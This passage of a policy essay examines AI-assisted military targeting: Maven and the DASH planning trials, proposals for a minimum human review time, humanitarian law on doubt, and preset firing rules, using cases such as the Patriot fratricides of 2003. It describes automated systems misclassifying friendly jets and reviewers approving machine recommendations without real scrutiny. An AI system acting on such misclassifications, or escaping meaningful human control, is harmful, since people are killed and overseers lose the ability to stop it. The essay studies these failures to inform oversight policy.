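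The 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that developed Maven through its Scarlet Dragon exercises, has timed part of this last delay. In the first exercise, in 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in the open, and the system passed its location to a Marine missile unit. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that this handover took 743 minutes, and that by 2024 the corps could do it in under one minute. The handover can be made faster without accepting weaker evidence that the object is a tank.

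Large language models may have made targeting even faster. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models make it five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Analysts can use them to ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Unlike the handover time, this estimate covers work that involves judgement, so some of the gain could come from less careful thought.

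Slow methods also cause errors. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air planners who keep target lists in spreadsheets at several headquarters. If one office moves a building to the no-strike list, another may attack it because it is still working from an old copy. A shared, current list should reduce both mistakes and delay. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also point out that large staffs and rigorous procedures did not prevent the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or of the Kunduz hospital in Afghanistan in 2015.

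This is good evidence that faster targeting need not be less accurate, though it does not establish that Maven's users are as accurate as before. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it bases this on the software's design, not on a count of errors. The result also depends on how well Maven recognises targets.

### Twenty people and 1,000 decisions

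In the 18th Airborne Corps, 20 people did the work of 2,000. Probasco compares them with the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, reputedly the most efficient such cell in US military history.

The corps was conducting an exercise that built up from simulations to live fire at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was at war with an enemy who hid and shot back. Networks and sensors also improved over the two decades in between, so Maven's AI cannot account for the whole hundredfold reduction. The reduction would probably still be substantial after allowing for these differences, and it would free people for other work, which might include checking targets.

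The Army's goal of 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour includes decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one, as Probasco explains, so it does not mean 1,000 attacks. A unit could reach the number by quickly rejecting hundreds of poor candidates, which would be useful as long as it did not also reject real threats.

Both figures measure staff and throughput, not accuracy. Twenty people could process as many targets as 2,000 people and make more errors, fewer errors or the same number. The corps does look for errors. In 2024 its deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, described sessions held every 90 days in which staff stand over analysts as the software labels objects, then test and adjust the algorithms, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. These sessions are also called "1,000 decisions an hour", and their error rates would be better evidence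 for judging the case for speed than that number is.

### The DASH experiments

In the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), developers spend two weeks building planning tools alongside military crews, and the Air Force then compares the software's output with people's on simulated problems. Officials said that the tools in the first sprint, in 2025, made planning seven times as fast with no more mistakes than people made, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

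DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, dealt with choosing aircraft and weapons for targets already identified. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, or about 400 times as many per minute. But not all of the software's plans would have worked, and the faults were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

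The Air Force's official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more favourable, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be true if people's plans also failed fairly often, but Henley gives no error rate for people in DASH-2. She reports that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90, though the higher figure is an estimate.

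The most striking numbers come from DASH-3, in September 2025, where American, Canadian and British personnel had to plan airstrikes, redirect aircraft from a damaged base, investigate a strange electronic signal and protect a drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that software produced plans in under a minute, up to 90 percent faster than traditional methods, and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans were valid. Going from 19 minutes to under one would be a cut of about 95 percent, more than the reported maximum of 90, so the figures may not all describe the same tasks.

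The best of several tools scored 97 percent, while the people as a group scored 48 percent. Picking the best tool after the test favours the software, because that tool's score may partly reflect luck. If six tools were each right 85 percent of the time and judges scored 30 plans from each, the best score would be about 93 percent on average. Luck of this kind could not produce a gap of 49 points, but the comparison would be fairer if it included the results for the average tool and the best human crew.

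The test conditions explain more of the gap. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that his team deliberately put people under stress and outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people often forgot or misremembered. The developers of the winning tool had cleaned the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the tool could use. Experienced staff working on familiar problems with equally well-prepared data might have done much better than 48 percent.

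However, tired people also face unfamiliar problems in real wars, so the test may be a fair guide to the first days of a conflict. It is a poorer guide to bad weather, because the simulation could not fully represent weather and staff added effects such as closed airfields by hand. Claude's example of a flawed plan from DASH-2 involved weather.

The Air Force judged the plans itself. Its published account omits who the judges were, what made a plan valid, and whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Independent judges who did not know each plan's source would make the result much more convincing. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up such options is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

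Neither DASH-2 nor DASH-3 tested whether software can tell a launcher from a truck. In DASH-2 the target was given, and a plan can match weapon, aircraft and route perfectly to a building the military has misidentified. The experiments support using fast software for planning, but they provide no reason to lower the standard of evidence for calling something a target.

### Who checks the plans

Faster software can move the bottleneck to the reviewer. Claude expected that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. Suppose that checking takes one minute per plan, whether people or software wrote it. In DASH-2, people would then need 19 minutes to write and check three plans, while the software and its reviewer would need just over ten minutes to produce and check ten plans. The software's advantage would fall from 400 times as many plans per minute to about six times.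 That is still a large gain, but checking would take up nearly all of the remaining time, so going much faster would require a shorter check.

Larger outputs make full review impossible. Two companies' tools in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A reviewer who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to read one tool's output. If 70 percent of the solutions were valid, more than 1,800 would be flawed.

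In practice, a crew would look only at the software's few top-ranked plans. If the flaws were independent, at least one of the top three would be sound 97 percent of the time. But software that ignores cloud in one plan will probably ignore it in all three. Subtle errors also take more expertise to catch, as Breaking Defense notes, so the reviewer may need to be one of the most experienced staff members.

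Supporters of speed can argue that machines can check plans as well as write them. A program can compare all 6,000 solutions with the weather forecast, the fuel available, the positions of friendly forces and the current no-strike list in far less time than a person needs to check one. The single adjustment in DASH-2 shows how much this could help. At more than 90 percent validity, fewer than 600 of the 6,000 solutions would be flawed, and the reviewer could concentrate on matters that no rule covers. Elizabeth Frost, who leads the DASH work at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said of a later sprint that a well-designed team of people and machines frees up the operator's attention (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*).

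Automatic checks work best for errors that someone has already understood and written into a rule. A check can confirm that a building is not on the no-strike list, but not that the list is complete. If the checking program uses the same faulty data as the planning program, it will approve the same mistakes. It could catch more of them by using a separate sensor or source, but getting new evidence may take time that the software was meant to save.

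People may also check less once they know that a machine has checked. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers may assume the software "already cross-checks everything", and that leaders who see it work quickly may underestimate how long human judgement takes. They estimate that software could schedule aircraft and weapons for air planning in minutes, but that with review and revision the job might still take a few hours, compared with 12 to 18 now. For ammunition supply, they suggest that planners could use the time saved either to respond sooner or to examine plans for longer. A unit trying to reach 1,000 decisions an hour would probably respond sooner.

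## The case for a guaranteed minimum of human review time

Commanders can use the time that software saves to check a proposed attack or to launch it sooner. Supporters of a guaranteed minimum don't want to leave this choice to each commander, because the pressure to attack sooner is strong. They argue that a person who approves an attack without time to understand it has not made a decision, even if the software logs an approval.

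Americans for Responsible Innovation illustrates the worry with an imaginary intelligence officer on a destroyer. Her console shows a fast attack boat closing on the fleet, gives a confidence score of 94 percent and recommends an attack. She has time to read the score, but not to ask whether the radio signal really came from the boat in the satellite image or whether the software's training data included that type of hull seen from that angle.

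Witnesses raised similar concerns with members of Congress on September 16, 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The commission is a bipartisan House body that cannot draft laws, so a binding minimum review time would have to come from other committees.

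### What the law requires when a target is in doubt

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, which takes time. It also requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Article 50 requires them to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and Article 52 extends this presumption to buildings normally used for civilian purposes, such as homes and schools.

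Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) points out that the duties to verify targets and to call off mistaken attacks bind the United States even without ratification, because they are also part of customary law. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to deny that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. Since a revision in July 2023, it has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

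If time runs out while the attacker still doubts that a person is a lawful target, the presumption requires holding fire. It doesn't settle how much doubt is enough, and no article gives a percentage. The officer's 94 percent score leaves a 6 percent chance of error even if the software is well calibrated. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only to substantial doubt that remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the duty to protect troops. Some such allowance is hard to avoid, since a crew that waited for certainty about every radar track could lose its ship.

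### How much time is "feasible"

The law sets no specific time for verification. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) takes its definition of "feasible" from a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A precaution is feasible if it is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations, so a ship's crew with 7 seconds can feasibly do much less than a planner with three days.

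Human Rights Watch adds that an attacker cannot create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. If a military chooses an AI-enabled method that leaves less time for verification, it remains responsible for the precautions it skipped. The group cites legal scholars but no court ruling for this reading of the law, though it follows naturally from a duty to do everything feasible. The argument applies most clearly to fixed buildings, where the attacker sets the pace, and least clearly to incoming missiles. A mobile launcher falls between the two because its crew decides when to drive away, but the attacker decides how many launchers to pursue at once and how many reviewers to assign.

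Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, warn that once high speed becomes routine, officers and lawyers may start to judge which precautions are "feasible" by that routine. They cite reports that US forces attacked about 5,000 targets in 96 hours early in the 2026 war against Iran, or one every 69 seconds. Each review wasn't necessarily short, because 20 people working in parallel around the clock could have given every target 23 minutes. But careful review would have required many more people, about 104 at every moment if each target needed two hours of one person's attention.

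Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states ensure, among other things, that users can mentally handle the speed and scale of any system. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it asked states to limit how long, where and on what scale they may operate, and to ensure that a person can intervene and switch them off in time. Neither organisation specifies a minimum review time in seconds.

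American policy does not guarantee a minimum review time. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that Hegseth's January memorandum had apparently removed this requirement. In a June letter to the armed services committees, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and two other groups treat the requirement as still in force, but object that the Pentagon can rewrite it at any time without a vote in Congress. They ask for a law requiring a human operator to approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

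### The five-second floor

About five weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) had proposed that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack.

| Part of the proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Scope | Cover lethal decisions about people or platforms, such as vehicles and ships, when the situation is not time-critical |
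| Exclusions | Exempt defences against incoming munitions, such as active protection systems and guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells |
| Waiver | Let operational commanders set the delay aside when a mission requires it, if Congress is notified |
| Longer delays | Leave commanders free to require more time, for example where many civilians are present |
| Certification | Require makers to document each system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses before they win a contract |

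The proposal makes human involvement the default and requires anyone who wants to remove it to justify doing so. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that five seconds cannot guarantee a good decision, but argues that training and a well-designed display are useless to an operator who has no time to apply them.

If a law required only a delay, a weapon could wait five seconds and then fire unless someone stopped it. So the law would also need to require a person to approve the target, as the June letter does.

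The exclusion for incoming munitions is a harder problem because it depends on correctly identifying the object. The crew of the Gettysburg fired at American jets believing they were missiles, so the exclusion would have removed the delay when a second look could have helped. In the 2003 Patriot shootdown that the group cites as evidence for its proposal, the system also classified a British Tornado jet as a missile. A rule based on the time remaining would work better. The crew with 60 seconds to decide about the slower missile can spare five of them whatever the object is, while a crew with 7 seconds may not be able to.

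### What the driver studies measured

Americans for Responsible Innovation bases its number mainly on research into drivers who take back control from automated cars. It concludes that people need about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation and gain little from extra time after about seven.

The main study it cites is *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017). The researchers showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from the driver's seat, with four or six other cars around. Each person watched 24 clips lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the cars on a map of the road and marked whether each was slower than, faster than or the same speed as their own. They could take as long as they liked over the map, so the experiment limited only their viewing time.

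Participants' counts of the cars improved with viewing time up to about 7 seconds, and their judgements of the cars' positions up to about 12, while their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. To check that easier scenes did not explain this, Lu and colleagues also compared pairs of clips that ended at the same moment but started at different times. The longer clip produced better speed judgements in 23 of 24 pairs.

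The experiment offers some support for a lower limit of 3 seconds. People placed cars in the correct lane more accurately after 3 seconds than after 1, with no further gain from longer clips. In a pilot study, seven people pressed a key when they felt ready to take over. None did so in under 3 seconds, but they generally considered 12 seconds sufficient. The upper limit of 7 seconds fits only the counting task. The main experiment did not test the proposed 5 seconds, which falls between two of the durations it did test.

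Other handover experiments give a wide range of times. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, drivers had 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard appeared. According to Lu and colleagues, they needed at least 8 seconds to detect it as accurately as people who had been driving all along. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimate that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain awareness. In another experiment, drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent (Claims Journal, 2017).

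| Task | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Count the surrounding cars | About 7 seconds |
| Place them on a map | About 12 seconds |
| Judge their relative speed | 20 seconds or more |
| Detect a hidden hazard as well as a driver already in control | At least 8 seconds |
| Resume control when nothing is urgent | 1.9 to 25.7 seconds |

The best evidence for five seconds comes from a simulator experiment that Lu and colleagues describe in their review. Few drivers with two seconds' warning got through a hazardous situation safely, while those with five or eight seconds did considerably better. In another simulator experiment, drivers with four seconds' warning looked at 29 percent of hidden hazards, and those with six seconds looked at 47 percent, which is much better but still less than half.

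A reviewer of targets usually has a harder task than a driver. Drivers know what cars look like, know that the other cars are real, and mostly need to avoid hitting them. A reviewer has to judge whether an object is what the software claims and whether attacking it would be lawful. Lu and colleagues warn that their figures may be too low even for driving, because their participants were mostly young people at an engineering university who were already paying attention. They also conclude that nobody can recommend one lead time for all situations, because the time needed depends on how complex the traffic is. The studies are good evidence that two or three seconds is too short for most decisions, but they do not show that five seconds is long enough for a lethal decision.

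### The ten-second lag in combat identification

The argument that a much longer delay would do harm relies on a different kind of experiment. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, had volunteers play a soldier guarding a checkpoint in a modified video game. Figures walked into view one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot enemies and spare friendly soldiers. Some volunteers used a hand-held map of friendly positions.

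In the second experiment, with 24 people, this map ran 10 seconds behind the soldiers' real movements in some rounds. The lag did not significantly affect how many enemies the volunteers shot, but they shot significantly more friendly soldiers. Warning the volunteers about the lag did not solve the problem.

The volunteers in Bryant and Smith's study did not have to wait before shooting. Their information was 10 seconds old, so a soldier walking at 1.4 metres a second would have been 14 metres from the position on the map. Bryant and Smith did not analyse how long decisions took, because they could not tell when a volunteer had first noticed a figure. Their result therefore sets no upper limit on thinking time, although Americans for Responsible Innovation treats the 10 seconds as a point beyond which waiting has real disadvantages. The result suggests a review period should show the operator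 live data, since five seconds spent studying a frozen picture would make that picture five seconds older.

The checkpoint also had no civilians. *Impact of civilians on the effectiveness of blue force tracking* (Bryant, 2012) noted that earlier tests had included only friends and enemies, and that civilians could make a map of friendly forces less useful. An empty spot on the map means no friendly soldier is there, but a civilian could be.

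### Waiting when nothing forces a decision

The case for waiting is strongest when an attack is optional. American forces in Afghanistan used the term "tactical patience" for holding fire and continuing to watch when nobody was in immediate danger. Larry Lewis led official US studies of civilian casualties there and later worked on the subject at CNA, a research organisation. He has argued that troops often mistook civilians for fighters, and that in many cases they could have taken longer to make sure who they were seeing.

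How many fighters escape during a longer review depends on how well the force can keep suspects in view. Suppose that a unit suspects 100 people of being fighters and that 20 of them are civilians. Ten more minutes of watching would clear 15 of the 20 and none of the fighters. If a drone keeps track of 95 percent of the suspects, waiting saves 15 civilians and lets 4 fighters escape. If the unit has no drone and loses track of 28 percent of the suspects, waiting saves about 16 civilians but lets about 22 fighters escape. These numbers are invented, but they show how better surveillance can allow a longer review with far fewer escapes.

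More time is useful only if the observers remain willing to change their minds. On August 29, 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. US forces had followed a car for about eight hours and interpreted the driver's ordinary errands as preparations for a bombing. The Air Force inspector general, who blamed confirmation bias among other failings, found that video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch. Nobody acted on this evidence, which could have stopped the strike.

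The attack on a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026 shows another limit of a minimum review time. According to press reports summarised by Human Rights Watch, a preliminary US investigation found that officers had created the target's coordinates from outdated intelligence. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base. Five more seconds with the same record would not have helped, but checking a recent satellite image might have. Because the building could not move, spending an hour on that check would have had little military downside. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former intelligence analyst who alleged that staff had repeatedly warned superiors about target records that had gone years without review. For fixed targets like this one, requiring a fresh source before each attack would probably protect more people than requiring a minimum number of seconds of review.

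### Objections to a fixed minimum

If China or Russia fields weapons that fire at machine speed, an American weapon that waits five seconds for human review will fire later. The delay matters more at short range. If two warships 20 km apart detect each other at the same moment and fire missiles that fly at 300 m/s, the missiles take 67 seconds to arrive, so the ship that waited five seconds still launches long before it is hit. If two armoured vehicles 1 km apart fire shells at 1,000 m/s, the shells arrive in one second, so a crew that has to wait five seconds may be killed before it can shoot.

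Americans for Responsible Innovation answers that slow data links already delay many systems and that commanders could obtain waivers. A required wait would still add to those delays, so this reply depends mostly on the waivers. If whole categories of close combat received standing waivers, the minimum would apply mainly to slower decisions, where it would do almost no harm. For example, if mobile launchers stay in place for 30 minutes on average, a five-second wait lets one in 360 escape.

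A minimum this short may also achieve very little. One person who spent five seconds on each target could approve 720 an hour, so two people could meet the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour without breaking the rule. The roughly 20-second checks that journalists reported from Gaza, which Human Rights Watch cites as an example of over-reliance on a machine, would be about four times as long as the minimum. Once the law set a number, a military could defend a five-second glance as compliant, and officers who wanted more time might find it harder to insist on it.

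Supporters can reply that every safety minimum carries this risk, and that the United States currently has no minimum. That is a fair defence of having a minimum, but not of setting it at five seconds. In its account of the Patriot shootdown, the group's own *Hands on the Trigger* argues that an operator with 10 seconds or less cannot process and override a recommendation, which implies that five seconds is also too short.

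The wording of a minimum review time would matter as much as its length. If ten recommendations appear at once and the rule only requires five seconds to pass before each attack, all ten waiting periods can run at the same time, leaving the operator an average of half a second per target. Congress could prevent this by guaranteeing each reviewer a separate minimum time for each target, which would also limit how many targets one person could approve in an hour.

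A fixed minimum would suit some cases badly. Reviewing a lone tank in a desert may take only a few seconds, while reviewing a van near a market may take many minutes. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that commanders can always add time, but commanders are the people under pressure to save it. A law could set longer minimums for a few easily recognised categories, such as people on foot, vehicles in towns and buildings last checked more than a year ago. Those categories would still be crude, and someone would have to place each target in the right one before the review began.

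## The case for setting the rules in advance and supervising the machine

A guaranteed five seconds of review is little use to a crew with seven seconds to decide, and no use to a tank crew with a third of a second. The alternative is for commanders and lawyers to decide, hours or days before an attack, what the weapon may fire at and under which conditions. In supervised automatic mode, the machine then applies those rules while a person watches and can stop it.

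Supporters argue that setting the rules in advance involves more human judgement than a rushed approval does. The people who write the rules can consult pilots, intelligence staff and lawyers. They can also test a draft rule against recordings of past flights and count how many friendly aircraft it would have attacked. A sailor with seven seconds can do none of this, and usually sees only the data the software has already used to classify the track.

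### Writing the rules

The table shows what a rule might look like for the warship facing a fast, low radar track. The settings are invented.

| Condition | Example | What it protects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Anti-ship missiles only | Boats, helicopters, people | The software puts a jet in the wrong class |
| Speed | Above 250 m/s | Helicopters and light aircraft | A fast jet meets the condition, and a slow attack drone does not |
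| Altitude | Below 30 m | Airliners | A missile may dive from high up |
| Course | Will pass within 1 km of the ship | Crossing traffic | A jet returning to the fleet may fly the same course |
| Zone | Outside the corridor for returning aircraft | Pilots who follow the procedure | A damaged jet may leave the corridor |
| IFF | No valid reply | Friendly aircraft with working equipment | The equipment fails at either end |
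| Time limit | 20 minutes after an attack warning | Traffic at quiet times | The attack comes later |
| Hold-fire control | A person can block the shot | Anything the supervisor recognises in time | The supervisor notices too late |

Every condition that spares harmless aircraft may also spare some missiles. If 99 percent of real missiles meet each of the first six conditions, and the exceptions are independent, 94 percent meet all six.

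The timing of the shot also determines how long a supervisor has to object. Against the slower missile, the ship can wait about 46 seconds before firing and still have time for a second shot, so the system could show the track at once and fire at the 46-second mark unless the supervisor objects. Against the faster missile, the ship can wait at most seven seconds. Waiting that long, instead of firing immediately, moves the interception from about 8 km away to the 5 km minimum, which leaves no margin for error.

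### Automatic defences already in service

Aegis uses rules of this kind, which the US Navy calls doctrine statements. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the system in his book *Army of None* (2018). Crews can choose settings ranging from manual control to a fully automatic mode that fires at any track matching an active statement. A separate switch blocks all launches.

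Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, is a last defence at a range of about 1.5 km. A missile at 300 m/s covers that distance in five seconds. The gun checks whether an object is approaching, whether its speed is within set limits and whether it could hit the ship, but it does not query identification friend or foe (IFF) transponders. The crew's main decision is therefore when to switch the gun to automatic. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of chaff, the metal strips that ships release to confuse missiles, and some rounds hit the battleship USS Missouri. The chaff met the gun's conditions, which did not cover what lay behind the target.

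On land, a version of the same gun defends bases against rockets and mortar shells. Its rounds self-destruct in the air so they don't fall on people below, and its crew has to keep it from firing through airspace that friendly helicopters are using.

Israel's Iron Dome predicts where each rocket will land and doesn't fire at those heading for open ground, which saves interceptors for the rockets that threaten people. Active protection systems on tanks have the least time. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 m away at 300 m/s arrives in a third of a second, so the commander has to decide beforehand whether to turn the system on, taking into account any soldiers walking beside the vehicle.

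Incoming munitions are the easiest class of target for such rules. Hardly anything harmless moves like a mortar shell, so speed and path identify it well. A shell also has nobody inside, so a false positive usually wastes ammunition without killing anyone, as long as the airspace behind it is clear. Both advantages weaken for munitions that resemble aircraft. A cruise missile flies at the speed of a jet, and an attack drone can look like a light aeroplane. The safety of a rule that permits fire only at munitions then depends on how well the software can tell a munition from an aircraft.

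### What the Pentagon's directive allows

American policy permits this design. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". A 2018 US government paper explained that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. An officer can therefore meet the standard by deciding where and when to activate a weapon and what it may attack.

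DOD policy does not require a human in the loop, though even senior officers have believed it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone office, "simply wrong" for saying in 2021 that policy required one.

Under the directive, writing a rule does not count as selecting a target. Choosing a particular flight of enemy aircraft does count, but choosing a general type of target, such as one model of tank, is too broad. A ship set to fire at any anti-ship missile therefore counts as an autonomous weapon, even if its officers wrote every condition for firing.

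Most autonomous weapons need a senior review, in which three officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The exemption for supervised close defence covers only weapons aimed at "materiel". Materiel means equipment, including aircraft with people in them, so a supervised air-defence weapon can qualify even though its mistakes could kill a crew. The Department of Defense's 2012 version of the policy had a similar exemption, which excluded "selecting humans as targets".

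In 2023 the department added an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the exemption made it easier to develop armed robots. The case for automatic fire is weaker here because the defender loses only a machine if the weapon fails to stop an attack, while firing at an aircraft by mistake could still kill a pilot.

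Exempt weapons still have to pass realistic tests. They must complete an engagement within the time and area their commander intended, or stop or get more input from the operator. Their displays must show the system's status and make clear how to switch functions off. The directive also acknowledges the trade-off between the two errors. It aims to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets". It gives no number for an acceptable level, so each programme has to choose one.

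The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) and a Harvard law clinic urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver.

### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a September 3 deadline for updating the directive and requires a review of the text every year. Later that month, Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, still treated the 2023 text as current, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new one by early December.

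A rushed revision could weaken the testing on which preset rules depend. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth how he would protect American and allied forces if the new version shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that links sensors to weapons, which it considers a weapon system in its own right.

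Frequent software updates also complicate rules set in advance. Wood and Hamilton note that small changes to a model's training data can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace, and that testing a new version can take longer than building the next one. Suppose officers allow a ship to fire at anything its software labels an anti-ship missile. An update that changes which tracks get that label also changes what the ship may fire at, even though the written rule stays the same. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development. This could find faults sooner, but crews would still need to know how each update had changed the weapon's behaviour.

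### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system killed three American and British airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot is the main test of this approach because its software classified targets by preset criteria and its crews had learned to rely on its classifications.

The first two deaths came at 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the display showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew queried the jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, got no answer and fired. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following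 its self-defence rules of engagement.

The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute, while Americans for Responsible Innovation bases its argument about the case on ten seconds or less. The longer figure deserves more weight because it comes from the official investigation. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet when its flight path changed.

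FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode", meaning that it was working without its normal links to other units because its communications equipment had not arrived. The software did not fire by itself. The inquiry found several separate failures.

| Failure | What happened | What might have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Machine classification | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a descending jet fitted them | Criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have |
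| IFF | The jet's equipment sent no reply, probably after a power failure, and appeared to its crew to be working | A warning in the cockpit, or a second check that did not use IFF |
| Data links | The battery could not see the wider air picture | Tracks from other radars and aircraft |
| Training | Crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | Exercises with misclassified friendly aircraft |
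| Rules of engagement | The rules allowed fire at a supposed missile on this evidence | A requirement for more evidence when time allowed |

Caplin called the first fault "wide classification criteria", as quoted in The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004). This fault was a human error made in advance, since the software applied the criteria people had given it. Better criteria might have saved the jet without any change in the crew's behaviour, as might a working data link under the existing criteria.

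The third death came on April 2, when Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White. The software had reported a ballistic missile. Accounts differ on whether it mistook the jet for that missile or the interceptors flew towards a false track and then homed in on the jet. In Scharre's account, the crew had left the battery in automatic mode but kept its launchers on standby, so it could not fire. When an order came to make the launchers ready, the crew took this as preparation, but the system already had a target that met its conditions for firing, so it fired once they were ready.

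The two losses therefore point to different problems. In the Tornado case, a person had to decide to fire and did, so there is little reason to think that human approval alone would have prevented the loss. In Scharre's account of the F/A-18 case, the crew did not realise that readying the launchers amounted to permission to fire. A display that warned them before the switch took effect could have given them a chance to stop.

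In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, credited Patriot with nine successful engagements of ballistic missiles, but found that identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed poorly and that batteries had lacked a shared picture of the airspace. It also judged that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a war with few missiles and about 41,000 friendly sorties. It recommended more operator involvement and control.

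Two of Patriot's 11 targets were friendly aircraft, and the other nine were missiles. The aircraft losses were rare relative to the number of sorties, at one for every 20,500, but they made up a large share of Patriot's engagements because there were so few real targets. Criteria that suited a mass attack were too loose for this war.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since its early years and studied the crews' performance after the war. He found that earlier tests had shown the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army had neither fixed the problem nor prepared the crews for it, whose training consisted mostly of routine drills. The Army had treated automation as a reason to require less expertise. Hawley concluded that supervising an automated system takes more expertise than operating a manual one, because the supervisor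 has to recognise the unusual case in which the machine is wrong.

### Situations the rules did not foresee

Critics object that nobody can write down every circumstance in advance. A set of conditions may look very safe because friendly aircraft would rarely meet each one, but a single fault can make an aircraft meet several at once. Suppose that one friendly flight in 100 briefly resembles a missile, one in 100 has a broken IFF and one in 100 strays from its corridor. If these are independent, one flight in a million meets all three conditions, and a war with 41,000 sorties would probably produce none. But if every power failure that breaks the IFF also disables the jet's navigation, so that every jet with a broken IFF also strays, the rate is one in 10,000, or about four flights in the same war.

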